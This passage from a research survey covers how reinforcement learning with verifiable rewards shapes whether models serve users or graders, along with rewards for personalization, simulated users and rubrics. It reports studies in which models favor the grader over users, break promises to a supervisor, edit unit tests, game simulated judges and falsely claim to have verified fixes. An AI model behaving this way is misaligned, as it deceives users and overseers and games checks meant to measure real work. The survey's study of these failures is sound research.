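| Llama 3 8B, OpinionQA | 53.5% | 67.7% | 72.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Value Kaleidoscope | 65.5% | 78.8% | 81.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, OpinionQA | 55.7% | 69.4% | 70.2% |

The models trained with RLVR reasoned before answering, and those in the supervised column didn't. But RLVR also beat supervised training that used written reasoning, so the chance to reason doesn't explain the whole advantage. The perspectives represent particular values or groups, and an individual may disagree with most of their group.

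The questions in *PersonaMem-v2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) depend on preferences that individual simulated users reveal only in passing in long chat histories, such as a favourite food in an email the user wants polished. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model briefly with supervised learning and then with GRPO. It scored 53.8% on multiple-choice questions and 56.0% on open-ended ones, ahead of both a version with supervised training only and GPT-5-Chat, which scored 45.6% and 46.2%.

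Four-fifths of the training questions were multiple choice, with rewards based on a fixed answer. Language models judged the responses to open-ended questions. When Jiang and colleagues trained only on multiple-choice questions, with the same number of samples, performance on open-ended questions fell by 13.1%. Training only on open-ended questions lowered performance by 18.2% on multiple-choice questions and 3.7% on open-ended ones. Jiang and colleagues suspect that the judges' rewards were too unstable to train on without the fixed answers.

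A model can thus learn to pick the response that suits a user without learning to write one equally well. PersonaFeedback's scores are therefore limited evidence of how well a model's own answers would suit a user.

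## Whose wishes a model follows when they conflict

A model's output can show whether the model was following the user or the verifier only when the user's request and the verifier's reward conflict. For example, a user may want honest progress reports while the reward depends only on a finished program. Training reinforces whatever earns the reward, so it could make the model favour the reward over the user's wishes in such cases.

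In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this shift in OpenAI's o3 model. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A grader is any automated process that scores the output, such as a verifier. Reward hacking is different because it doesn't require any idea of a grader. For example, a model can learn to skip difficult tests out of habit. A reward-seeking model may also behave well, as long as it expects good behaviour to score well.

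*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the same study, gives an example in which a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number. A stray block of metadata described a grader that rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Prompts like this are an unreliable test, because a capable model may disbelieve them or recognise a trap. In one case, GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and user as a test and followed the user. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it further:

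1. They described a fictional world in which one party has a certain preference, such as a grader that gives higher scores to code with double quotation marks.
2. A language model expanded each description into about 4,600 documents, including news articles, memos and academic papers. These state what the party prefers but never show an AI model acting on it, so there is no behaviour to copy.
3. They trained one copy of the model on documents in which the grader rewards double quotes and users prefer single ones. They trained a second copy with the two preferences swapped.
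4. Both copies did the same coding tasks, and the researchers counted how often each used double quotes.

The documents need to cover what a second party wants as well. In early experiments, they covered only one party at a time, and models inferred what the others wanted. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law required a certain style and concluded that the leadership must want it too. Similarly, a model that adopts the grader's style might be trying to please users, unless it has also learned that users prefer the opposite.

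Let $R_1$ be the rate of double quotes when the grader rewards them, and $R_2$ the rate when users prefer them. The measure is the gap in log-odds,

$$\Delta=\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}.$$

On this scale, a rise from 50% to 60% counts about as much as one from 90% to 93%. A simple model shows what the gap captures. Suppose the model's own habit contributes $b$ to the log-odds, its belief about the grader moves them by $g$, and its belief about users moves them by $u$. The two copies then have log-odds of $b+g-u$ and $b-g+u$, so

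$$\Delta=2(g-u).$$

The model's own taste in quotation marks cancels out. A gap of zero could mean that neither belief matters or that both matter equally.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right party in nearly every test. The exception was the version trained to please users, which slightly favoured the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers suspect its training didn't fully overcome the original model's leaning toward the grader.

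### Results from one training run

They then tested four checkpoints from a single o3 run that trained for capabilities, with no safety training. They used three harmless choices of coding style and four parties: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional EU regulation. They fine-tuned 36 models per checkpoint to cover every pair of parties in both directions for each choice.

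Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the gap in favour of the grader over each of the three other parties grew from the early to the late checkpoints. The gaps among those three stayed flat or changed much less. It is more likely that the grader gained influence than that the other three all lost it together, because the fictional regulation probably had little influence to lose.

The increase was clear on short Python problems and on Broken Promises, a test described below. It was smaller, and the evidence was mixed, on ethical dilemmas combined with coding and on programming exercises in a realistic working environment. Of these tests, the programming exercises are the closest to ordinary work.

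In Broken Promises, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it can't finish the task without that tool. This time, the documents described a conflict between finishing the task and being honest, in which the grader rewarded one and OpenAI's leadership wanted the other. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
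|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The gap grew from 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model faces negative consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports.

The late checkpoint had broken its promises about as often before reading any documents, so the documents didn't cause its high rate of broken promises. The early checkpoint had also broken its promise much more often before this training than after it. How much honesty depended on the grader did change during the run. Believing that honesty would be rewarded was enough to make the late checkpoint keep its promise nearly every time, even though the documents in that condition said OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished.

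This is much stronger evidence than a comparison of products such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, because the checkpoints come from the same run and were given the same documents. If the documents made the grader sound more believable than users, that bias would affect every checkpoint, so it couldn't easily explain a growing gap.

The comparison lacks a parallel run with a different reward. Later checkpoints are more capable and reason for longer, which might help them recall the documents. Højmark and colleagues checked these explanations and found that none accounted for the increase, but they acknowledge that a single run may not be typical.

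A second before-and-after comparison directly involves RLVR, using two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks with unit tests as the verifier. Both models learned to edit the tests. Højmark and colleagues measured how far each model followed the grader's preference between two ways of building a list in Python. For gpt-oss-120b, the average gap rose from 33 percentage points before training to 86 after. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15, which fits Redwood's impression that this model had learned less from the training. Because both runs rewarded cheating, we can't tell from them whether RLVR with tamper-proof tests would have the same effect.

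### Why varied training favours general strategies

Arguments about why traits spread during training have mostly been qualitative. Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues developed Apollo Research's Trait Selection Decomposition to test these arguments with measurements. *Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

An equation in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) helps to show how this could happen. Let $x$ be the share of responses that show some behaviour, and $d$ the amount by which their average advantage exceeds that of the other responses. Advantages in a GRPO group sum to zero, so responses with the behaviour average $(1-x)d$ and the rest average $-xd$. Each kind of response changes its own log-weight in proportion to its share times its average advantage, which gives $x(1-x)d$ for one and $-x(1-x)d$ for the other. The log-odds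 $L$ of the behaviour therefore change at the rate

$$\frac{dL}{dt}\approx 2k\,d\,x(1-x),$$

where $k$ is a constant that depends on the training settings. Rare behaviours spread slowly at first. With a constant advantage, going from 1% to 2% of responses takes nearly eight times as long as going from 10% to 20%.

Suppose training lasts 10,000 batches, divided equally among the kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind gets 1,000 batches of practice if there are 10 kinds, but only 10 batches if there are 1,000 kinds. A strategy that works on every kind gets all 10,000 batches in both cases, if practice on one kind carries over fully to the others.

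The general strategy can therefore dominate even if it starts out much rarer. By the equation above, a strategy that starts in 0.01% of responses spreads sooner than equally rewarding tricks that start in 1% if training includes more than about 100 kinds of task. Similarly, in the toy model in *Physics of RL*, the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training must be for it to dominate.

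However, many useful strategies are general too, including reading the request carefully and checking one's work. Reward-seeking gains an advantage over following the request only on tasks where the verifier rewards something else. If the verifier always rewards following the request, then $d=0$ and the variety of training tasks makes no difference. Better verifiers should therefore weaken the pressure toward reward-seeking, even when training is very varied.

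The *Beam* report also provides some evidence that the equation is useful. Predictions of how a behaviour would later change were more accurate when they combined its frequency after supervised training with its advantage under the reward. Some alignment-relevant behaviours changed greatly during reinforcement learning, so their frequency beforehand was not a sufficient guide.

### Selfishness learned in a game

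If training made a model more selfish in general, it could also neglect the people it serves without thinking about a grader. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a model to maximise its payoff in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. With typical payoffs, the players each get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The table shows a player's total over ten rounds.

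| Player's strategy | Opponent always cooperates | Opponent copies the player's last move |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 30 | 30 |
| Always defect | 50 | 14 |

Jiao and colleagues trained a model against a cooperative opponent, and it learned to defect. They then gave it three other tests: the Dictator Game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum of money; the Social Value Orientation task, in which the player chooses between divisions that favour itself or someone else; and a questionnaire about narcissism. The trained model was consistently more selfish and individualistic than the original.

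A program can calculate a game payoff from the outcome, just as it can calculate a verifier's reward, without asking for anyone's opinion. But in this game, defecting raises the model's reward at the partner's expense, so the reward directly favours selfishness. Mathematics problems involve no partner, and rewarding correct answers does not obviously favour selfishness. A closer parallel is work where passing the check can conflict with the client's interests. For example, an agent rewarded for the number of support tickets it closes could gain by closing them before solving the customers' problems.

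The result therefore shows that a tendency learned from one reward can carry over to other situations, but not that ordinary RLVR makes models selfish. Training the same model against an opponent that retaliates would be a good control, because cooperation would then earn more reward. If the model still became more selfish, something other than a reward for exploiting its partner would have to be the cause.

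Other studies disagree about how far the effects of narrow training spread. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) examines cases in which they spread widely. Its best-known example is supervised training on insecure code, which led models to give malicious advice on unrelated subjects. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* found much less spread. The model learned to cheat in some contexts and sometimes found new ways to cheat, but it didn't become more broadly misaligned.

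### From implanted beliefs to ordinary requests

The o3 results show how a model resolves a conflict between two implanted beliefs. The documents described what users in general prefer, but a real user can state a wish in the prompt. A model that ignores the supposed habits of programmers might still follow a direct instruction. Using the grader's preferred quotation marks also does a user very little harm. The honesty tests involve higher stakes, but their scenarios resemble those in the documents.

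In ordinary use, the model has only the beliefs about graders that it picked up in training. Two of the o3 checkpoints acted on such beliefs in tests designed to reveal reward-seeking. They reasoned about a grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts and took actions aimed at one in 39% to 42%. Ordinary requests would probably provoke less of this behavior. The rates were almost the same for both checkpoints, so they don't show the growing gap found with implanted beliefs.

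The method could also underestimate reward-seeking, because the models often failed to recall the documents during more complex tasks, and beliefs they don't recall may have little effect. Most of the tasks were short, so the results provide little evidence about the long projects in which a client's wishes matter most.

### Whether later training removes the effect

Users don't normally work with checkpoints like these. Developers usually add safety training and training on human preferences before release, which could reward a model for being honest and following the user's wishes. This training would directly discourage reward-seeking if it included cases where the model predicts that the grader will reward one thing but gets the reward for doing what the user wants.

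Good behaviour may also spread beyond the training tasks. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) used open models to repeat the experiment by Jagadeesh and colleagues. Rewarding traits such as truthfulness improved GPT-OSS-20B in areas it hadn't been trained on and made it more resistant to prompts that assign it a harmful persona. The effects on other models were much weaker, which Samyani and Jozdien attribute mainly to the quality of their training data and to newer models having less room to improve.

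The main reason for doubt is that safety training also uses a grader. If honesty earns the reward, a model that would be honest anyway scores no higher than one that is honest only because it expects to be graded. In GRPO, equal scores mean equal advantages, so training doesn't favour either model. The late o3 checkpoint's 9% rate of broken promises shows how convincing the second kind of honesty can look. Højmark and colleagues also cite earlier work in which training against scheming carried over less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders.

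The 33-point gap in gpt-oss-120b is more direct evidence that some of the effect can survive safety training, because OpenAI had completed that training before releasing the model. Without an earlier checkpoint, though, we can't tell whether the training had reduced a larger gap. Kimi K2.5's gap of 2 points shows that a strong leaning toward the grader isn't inevitable, although documents about OpenAI's graders may have had less effect on another company's model. Applying the same test to o3 just before and just after its safety training would measure the effect of that training directly.

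## Adding user effort and preferences to the task reward

Developers can also design the reward from the start so that the model loses reward for wasting the user's time and gains it for respecting their wishes. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained one copy of a model with such a reward and other copies with parts of the reward removed. They call the method PPP, for productive, proactive and personalized. Because the runs start from the same model and differ in the reward, they provide better evidence of the effect of a task-only reward than a comparison of finished models would.

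### UserVille

The training environment, UserVille, turns two existing benchmarks into conversations with simulated users. In tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues, the agent reads a bug report and has to find the functions that a fix would change. In tasks from BrowseComp-Plus, it answers research questions that take many searches.

A language model first rewrites each prompt to keep at most one key detail. This cuts the average bug report from 194 words to 11 and the average research question from 97 words to 18. For example, one original question describes a teenager who went missing several times between 2014 and 2018 and asks what colour shirt they were last wearing in 2018. The vague rewrite asks about the shirt without describing the teenager.

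A second language model simulates the user. It has the original prompt and answers the agent's questions. In one example, the user reports a confusing error after removing a column from a table of time series. The agent fails to reproduce the error and asks what steps led to it. The user explains that they had marked a second column as required and then removed that column. The agent then writes the correct fix.

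Each simulated user has one of 20 preferences. Training uses 12 of them, one of which is having no preference. Most of the 12 concern how many questions the agent asks, when it asks them and how technical they are. The other eight appear only in testing and concern the form of the questions. For example, some users want questions in Italian, while others want them to avoid commas, include a joke or be valid JSON.

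All 20 preferences are about the agent's questions rather than the finished code or answer, so a client's wish to avoid outside libraries, for example, would not affect the score.

The simulated user also grades each question by the effort it takes to answer:

- Low effort means that the answer is in the original prompt, so the user already had it in mind.
- Medium effort means that the user can't or won't answer.
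- High effort means that the user has to go beyond the original prompt, for example by reading documentation.

For evaluation, a session gets the effort grade of its most demanding question. A session also counts as high effort if the prompt was vague and the agent gave a wrong solution without asking any questions, because the user then has to find and correct the mistake.

### The combined reward

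The reward for an attempt is

$$R=R_{\text{task}}+R_{\text{proactivity}}+R_{\text{personalization}}.$$

The task reward comes from a verifier, as in ordinary RLVR. The proactivity reward adds 0.05 if every question is low effort, and subtracts 0.1 for each medium-effort question and 0.5 for each high-effort one. The personalization reward adds 0.05 if the agent fully complies with the user's preference, and subtracts a penalty that depends on the preference.

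| What the user wants | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Very short questions | 0.1 for each question that breaks the rule |
| Multiple-choice questions only | 0.5 for each question without options |
| No questions | 1 if the agent asks any |
| At least three questions | 1 for each question short of three |

A program applies some of these rules, such as the limits on the number of questions, and the simulated user judges others.

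Sun and colleagues clip the reward to between 0 and 1 before comparing attempts. Suppose a user wants very short questions, and the task reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure.

| Attempt | Task | Proactivity | Personalization | Total | Clipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solves the task after a short, low-effort question | 1 | +0.05 | +0.05 | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| Solves the task after a long, medium-effort question | 1 | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
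| Fails after a long, high-effort question | 0 | −0.50 | −0.10 | −0.60 | 0 |

Clipping removes both bonuses from the first attempt. A solution reached without any questions would also score 1, so a good question adds nothing to the reward for a successful attempt with no penalties. Its only benefit there is to make success more likely. If a successful attempt does have a penalty, a bonus can offset it. For example, if the question in the second attempt had been short, the total would have been $1-0.10+0.05=0.95$.

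Failed attempts, by contrast, can keep bonuses of up to 0.10, but clipping removes any penalty that would take the total below zero. A failed attempt with one high-effort question therefore scores the same as one with ten such questions.

The largest penalties can outweigh the reward for solving the task. If a user wants at least three questions and the agent solves the task without asking any, the penalty of 3 reduces the reward to zero. If a user wants no questions and the agent solves the task after one low-effort question, the reward is $1+0.05-1=0.05$. An agent that fails without asking anything earns at least as much, because it complied with the preference. For this user, training gives the model no reason to ask even when the task is impossible without an answer. Some people who dislike questions might accept that, but many would surely rather answer one question than have the task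 fail.

### From clipped rewards to advantages

Sun and colleagues train with a variant of GRPO. Their published formula for the advantage is

$$A_i=\frac{\operatorname{clip}(R_i,0,1)-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

It clips the reward of the attempt in question but not the rewards used to compute the mean and standard deviation. This changes the result a lot for a group of the three attempts above.

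| Attempt | Advantage as published | Advantage if every reward is clipped |
|---|---|---|
| Solves, good question | +0.76 | +0.93 |
| Solves, poor question | +0.49 | +0.46 |
| Fails, poor question | −0.58 | −1.39 |

The published version penalizes the failed attempt much less, and the advantages no longer sum to zero. In a group where every attempt fails, it could reinforce all of them. If half the totals are −0.5 and half are −1, the mean is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.25, so each failed attempt, with its reward clipped to 0, gets an advantage of $(0+0.75)/0.25=+3$. Training on this would be strange, so the formula may be a mistake, and the code may clip every reward before computing the mean and standard deviation.

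Even with every reward clipped, the size of a bonus or penalty matters less than it seems, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight attempts in a group solve the task, and two of them lose 0.1 for asking a medium-effort question while the others score 1. The two get an advantage of −1.73 and the other six get +0.58, the same as if the two had failed the task. A penalty of 0.5 would give the same advantages. The coefficients affect the balance between task success and the user's effort and preferences only in groups where some attempts succeed and others fail.

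Preliminary tests show that both penalties and bonuses affected the model's behaviour.

| Reward setting | Questions | Good questions | Share that were good |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalties or bonuses | 4.65 | 2.39 | 51% |
| Penalties only | 0.81 | 0.72 | 90% |
| Penalties and bonuses | 1.10 | 1.02 | 93% |

The penalties cut the number of questions by more than 80% and eliminated most of the good ones. Adding the bonuses brought some good questions back. If these tests used the same clipping, that effect can't have come from clean successes, because clipping removes the bonuses there. It probably came from failed attempts, where asking a good question now scored higher than asking a bad one or none at all.

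### What the task reward does on its own

The main ablation starts from Seed-OSS-36B, an open 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance. Its two scores, F1 and personalization, are for function localization with vague prompts and are averaged over the 20 preferences. F1 combines the share of the agent's chosen functions that are right with the share of the right functions that it found. Personalization is the percentage of sessions that follow the user's preference.

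| Training reward | F1 | Personalization |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 38.59 | 69.07 |
| Task only | 56.77 (+18.18) | 57.43 (−11.64) |
| Task, proactivity and personalization | 56.26 (+17.67) | 89.26 (+20.19) |

Training on the task reward alone made the agent much better at the task and worse at following preferences. On BrowseComp-Plus, it lowered personalization by 16.55 points. Training on the full reward raised F1 by nearly as much and also raised personalization well above its starting level.

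This is controlled evidence that a task-only reward can reduce preference following, and that a model can improve at the task without this decline. It doesn't show why the decline happens. The task reward may have favoured attempts that ignored the preference, or preference following may have faded because nothing in the reward maintained it. A run with random rewards would help to separate these explanations.

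The number of questions could also account for part of the drop. A session counts as following the preference only if every question the agent asks respects it. If the agent respects a preference in 90% of its questions, a session with one question has a 90% chance of complying, but at 4.65 questions the chance falls to about 61%. An agent that learns to ask more questions can therefore score lower on personalization even if each question is just as likely to respect the preference.

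The results for the held-out JSON preference are harder to explain this way. When Sun and colleagues left out the personalization reward, compliance with this preference fell from about 1.00 to about 0.30. The description of that run suggests that it kept the penalties for demanding questions, which would have given the agent little reason to ask many more of them. Without the personalization reward, average compliance over all eight held-out preferences, which the model had never practised, rose at first and then began to fall after about 100 training steps. With the full reward, it kept improving.

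Agents trained only on task reward may be especially likely to stop following the JSON preference. A simulated user who wants multiple-choice questions answers "I don't know" to any other kind, so an agent that breaks that preference gets less information, which indirectly lowers its task reward. UserVille's description of the JSON preference includes no such refusal. If the user answers anyway, the formatting doesn't affect success, and a task reward gives the agent no incentive to follow it. Scoring each preference separately under the task-only reward would test this explanation. Compliance should hold up best where breaking the preference makes the task harder.

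Sun and colleagues also argue that the full reward makes agents more productive, because agents without a proactivity reward ask many poor questions instead of dealing with what is blocking them. The function-localization scores don't support this claim. The task-only run scored half a point higher on F1, so the extra rewards lowered performance only slightly on this task.

### When the agent asks

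An agent needs to ask questions when the prompt is vague. Without interaction, F1 was 64.50 on the precise prompts and 44.11 on the vague ones. Letting an untrained model ask questions didn't help, because it asked them badly.

After training with the full reward, the agent asked at least one question on 100% of vague localization tasks, up from 50%, and on 85% of vague research questions, up from 51%. It still seldom asked when the prompt was precise, so it had learned to recognize missing information. Medium-effort questions increased early in training and then decreased, while high-effort ones stayed rare. Without the proactivity reward, both kinds kept increasing.

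Sun and colleagues score personalization only when the agent asks a question, so the increase in asking makes the scores harder to compare. The starting model's score covers about half of its localization sessions, while the fully trained model's covers nearly all of them. The two sets of sessions may differ in difficulty or in the mix of preferences. The 20-point gain is probably too large to come from selection alone, but the exact size of the improvement is uncertain.

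The same rule affects comparisons of finished models. GPT-5 scored 12.96 for personalization and GPT-4.1 scored 53.04, although GPT-5 was more productive. This looks like the pattern Masters and colleagues described, in which task performance improves but adaptation does not. However, the two models may have asked questions in different sessions, and they differ in much more than RLVR.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether the skill transfers from finding functions to fixing the bugs. On 100 full SWE-bench tasks with vague prompts, success rose from 29% to about 36%, and the average number of questions rose from 0.1 to 1.8. With the original, precise prompts, success fell from 55.8% to about 53.0%. A difference of under three points on 100 tasks could easily be chance. If it is real, it is a small loss for users who write precise prompts, which leave the agent little to ask about.

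### Thirty-three programmers

Simulated users supplied the rewards and most of the evaluation, so Sun and colleagues also recruited 33 people with programming experience. The participants worked with three agents on the same 100 SWE-bench tasks, for 300 sessions. PPP-36B is Seed-OSS-36B trained with the full reward on function localization.

| Measure | Seed-OSS-36B | PPP-36B | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
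| Average overall rating | 3.45 | 3.75 | 3.79 |
| Problems resolved | 70% | 71% | 85% |

PPP-36B resolved almost exactly as many problems as the model it came from, so its higher rating probably reflects better interaction. It asked questions in 98% of sessions, compared with 35% for the other agents, and participants thought it asked about the right number in 79% of cases. They said it followed their preferences in 67.7% of sessions, more often than either of the other agents.

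The rating gain of 0.30 is modest. If individual ratings varied by about one point, the gain would be roughly two standard errors, and that estimate treats the 300 sessions as independent even though they involved only 33 people. The study also left out the model trained on the task reward alone, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the proactivity and personalization rewards.

The programmers gave GPT-5 the highest overall rating, despite its very low personalization score in UserVille. PPP-36B had beaten GPT-5 by 21.6 points in UserVille, averaged over both kinds of task and all three measures. A third of that average depends on the style of the agent's questions, and the average evidently doesn't match what these programmers valued. They may have cared more about whether the bug was fixed.

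The written feedback was mixed too. Participants liked PPP-36B's clarifying questions, but some complained that the questions were too numerous or too general, or that the model repeated itself or kept returning to the same point when they couldn't supply a detail. It sometimes claimed to have verified a fix when the tests couldn't run.

### Simulated effort and real effort

PPP-36B asked these participants more high-effort questions than the other two agents did, although such questions had been rare in simulation. Sun and colleagues attribute this partly to the difference between simulated and real effort.

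The effort UserVille measures is likely to differ from the effort a real user would spend. It counts a question as low effort if the original prompt contains the answer, which a simulated user can look up instantly in a few hundred words of text. The person who filed the time-series bug may have forgotten how they set up the table, or may never have known which detail mattered. Because about 95% of each bug report is removed, the agent also has unusually many questions to choose from that the simulated user can readily answer. Participants in the human study could also answer more easily than most clients, because they could see the full problem description and the correct fix.

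The definition also has no grade for redundant questions. If the agent asks about something that a precise prompt already contains, the question is low effort under the published definition because the answer is in the prompt, but a real user would find it annoying.

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) treat redundant questions as a separate category. They removed selected kinds of information from bug reports, which cut the success rate of their coding agent, Seed-OSS-36B, from 43.8% to 23.7%. They then trained a separate model with 8 billion parameters to ask questions before the coding began. Its reward favoured information that tends to matter for success, such as error messages, and questions that a user could answer. The coding agent resolved 36.8% of issues whether this model or GPT-5 asked the questions, but the user had to answer only 3.0 questions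 per issue from this model, compared with 5.1 from GPT-5.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues decided what a user could answer by checking whether the information appeared in the full issue, much as UserVille does. They acknowledge that real users may know more or less than the issue contains.

Simulated users also behave differently from people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people who played the customer in 165 customer-service tasks. People replied in three words or fewer in 29% of turns, compared with 1% for GPT-4o, while simulators volunteered details and stayed polite when the agent made mistakes. The same agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Effort grades from such cooperative simulators will tend to miss impatience. Zhou and colleagues warn that their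 results may not extend to coding, but UserVille relies on the same kind of simulator, and the two studies share several authors.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) found in *Lost in Simulation* that switching the user simulator changed an agent's success rate on retail tasks by up to 9 percentage points. The simulators were worst at simulating speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

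Sun and colleagues trained an agent with GPT-5-Nano as the simulated user and then tested it with four other simulators. F1 stayed between 54.7 and 58.1. Proactivity ranged from 74.9 to 89.5 and personalization from 83.3 to 95.9, so those two scores depend more on which model simulates the user. Proactivity was 75.6 with GPT-5-Nano, close to the bottom of its range, which suggests that the agent hadn't simply learned to exploit the simulator it trained with.

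That can happen when a language model both plays the user and gives the reward. *Pushing Forward Pareto Frontiers of Proactive Agents with Behavioral Agentic Optimization* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that wrote long answers to confuse the simulated judge into revealing the solution or awarding undeserved credit. With UserRL, an existing training method, only about 15% of the reward earned in training carried over to a different judge.

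### Putting a value on a question

Without special training, agents are still poor at asking users for missing information. *iPrefBench* (2026) tests agents that operate mobile phones on tasks where some missing details are in the user's history and others are known only to the user. The best agent obtained 44.3% of the information that it could get only by asking. Between 60% and 77% of the agents' questions were necessary. Adding a clarification phase increased the information they obtained and their success rate, but also the share of their questions that were unnecessary.

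A reward that simply charges for every interaction has the opposite problem. If $R$ is the task reward and $U$ is the number of times the agent involves the user, training maximizes

$$R-wU,$$

where $w$ is the price of each interaction. Yao and colleagues tried three prices and found that charging could reduce the burden on the user but also hurt task performance. They had more success with supervised examples of good planning and a narrower penalty, which applies when the agent turns to the user twice in a row without gathering any information in between. In one of their puzzle environments, this reduced the share of actions that involved the user from 38% under UserRL to 21%, and the agent's first answer was right slightly more often.

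PPP penalizes only questions that are hard to answer, but an easy question can also be useless. Suppose an agent has to choose between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking when the user has to arrive would help it choose. Asking which airline the user prefers would not, even though the question is easy to answer and tells the agent something about the user. In UserVille, both questions would count as low effort if the original prompt contained the answers, and the bonus would be the same whichever one the agent asked.

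Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, measure how much a question helps. At a given point in a conversation $h$, they run several attempts in which the agent asks about a topic $z$ and several in which it proceeds as it normally would. The value of the question is the difference in average results,

$$g(h,z)=Q(h,z)-V(h),$$

where $Q$ is the expected score if the agent asks and $V$ the expected score if it proceeds. If an agent succeeds 70% of the time after asking and 40% of the time otherwise, the question is worth 0.30. If the agent later learns to find the information itself and succeeds 65% of the time without asking, the same question is worth only 0.05. A fixed bonus can't reflect that change.

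Huang and colleagues use these differences to train both the agent and a small controller that predicts which questions are worth asking. With a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, the method had the highest average score in all ten test settings, and it led the next-best method by 13.2 points in a travel-planning environment. They also compared freezing the controller with updating it as the agent improved, and updating worked better in all six settings they tested.

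The value of asking a question includes a penalty for the user's time only if the benchmark specifies one, so someone still has to decide how large the penalty per minute should be. The method also requires running the conversation twice from the same point with the same user, once with the question and once without. This is easy with a simulated user but not possible with a real person, who would remember the first run.

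## Turning a stakeholder's wishes into checkable criteria

Sun and colleagues wrote the bonuses and penalties in PPP by hand, for 20 preferences about how an agent asks questions. A client's wishes about the finished work are too varied to handle this way. A more general method is to use a rubric, a weighted list of criteria that a verifier can check one by one. The verifier scores an output from 0 to 1 on each criterion, and the output's value to the client is the weighted sum of these scores, as in Manager Agent Gym's measure of preference alignment.

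Suppose a client wants a market summary that is both correct and brief, and two drafts are available.

| Draft | Correctness | Brevity | Value with weights 0.6 and 0.4 | Value with weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.81 |

The first client should get draft B and the second should get draft A. The preferred draft changes when the weight on correctness passes $5/7$, or about 0.71. If a client's priorities change, new weights reorder the drafts without retraining a model or repeating a check. But they can't improve the drafts, and a model trained with the old weights keeps the habits those weights rewarded.

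When each of two drafts is better on some criteria, their scores can't determine which is better overall unless the criteria have weights. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, gave GPT-6.1-sol pairs of responses like this without specifying how to weigh the criteria against each other. In 29.8% of 400 cases, the model named a winner without saying what trade-off it had assumed. If a judge like this supplied the rewards, it would train the policy on its own priorities instead of the client's.

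### Fixed rubrics as rewards

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method that most later work builds on. Each training prompt has its own fixed rubric, a language model judges the response against it, and GRPO uses the score as the reward. RLVR is the special case in which the rubric's only criterion is that the answer is correct.

A language model wrote the rubrics for about 40,000 questions in medicine and science, working from reference answers. It labelled each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, with weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9 respectively. One question is how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the safe answer is to start with about 150. The rubric has two essential criteria (applying the formula and recommending the safe dose), three important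 ones, one optional one and one pitfall, for a total weight of 5.3. An answer that met every criterion except the safe dose would still score $4.3/5.3=0.81$.

Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and compared rubrics with a judge that rated each response from 1 to 10. In the best rubric method, the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating. This method scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions. It also did better than the weighted sum, but it lacks the explicit weights that a client could adjust.

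A second experiment, on 1,000 held-out HealthBench prompts, shows where the gains came from.

| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's rating | 23.9% |
| Judge's rating, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric that people wrote | 34.8% |

Showing the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2. So most of the improvement came from telling the judge what a good answer contains. GPT-4o-mini supplied the training rewards and also judged the main HealthBench results, so the model may partly have learned what that judge scores highly.

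Removing the importance labels from the rubrics didn't lower the HealthBench score, which was 38.8% without them and 37.2% with the full rubrics. But HealthBench measures a shared medical standard, so weights may still matter when clients want different things.

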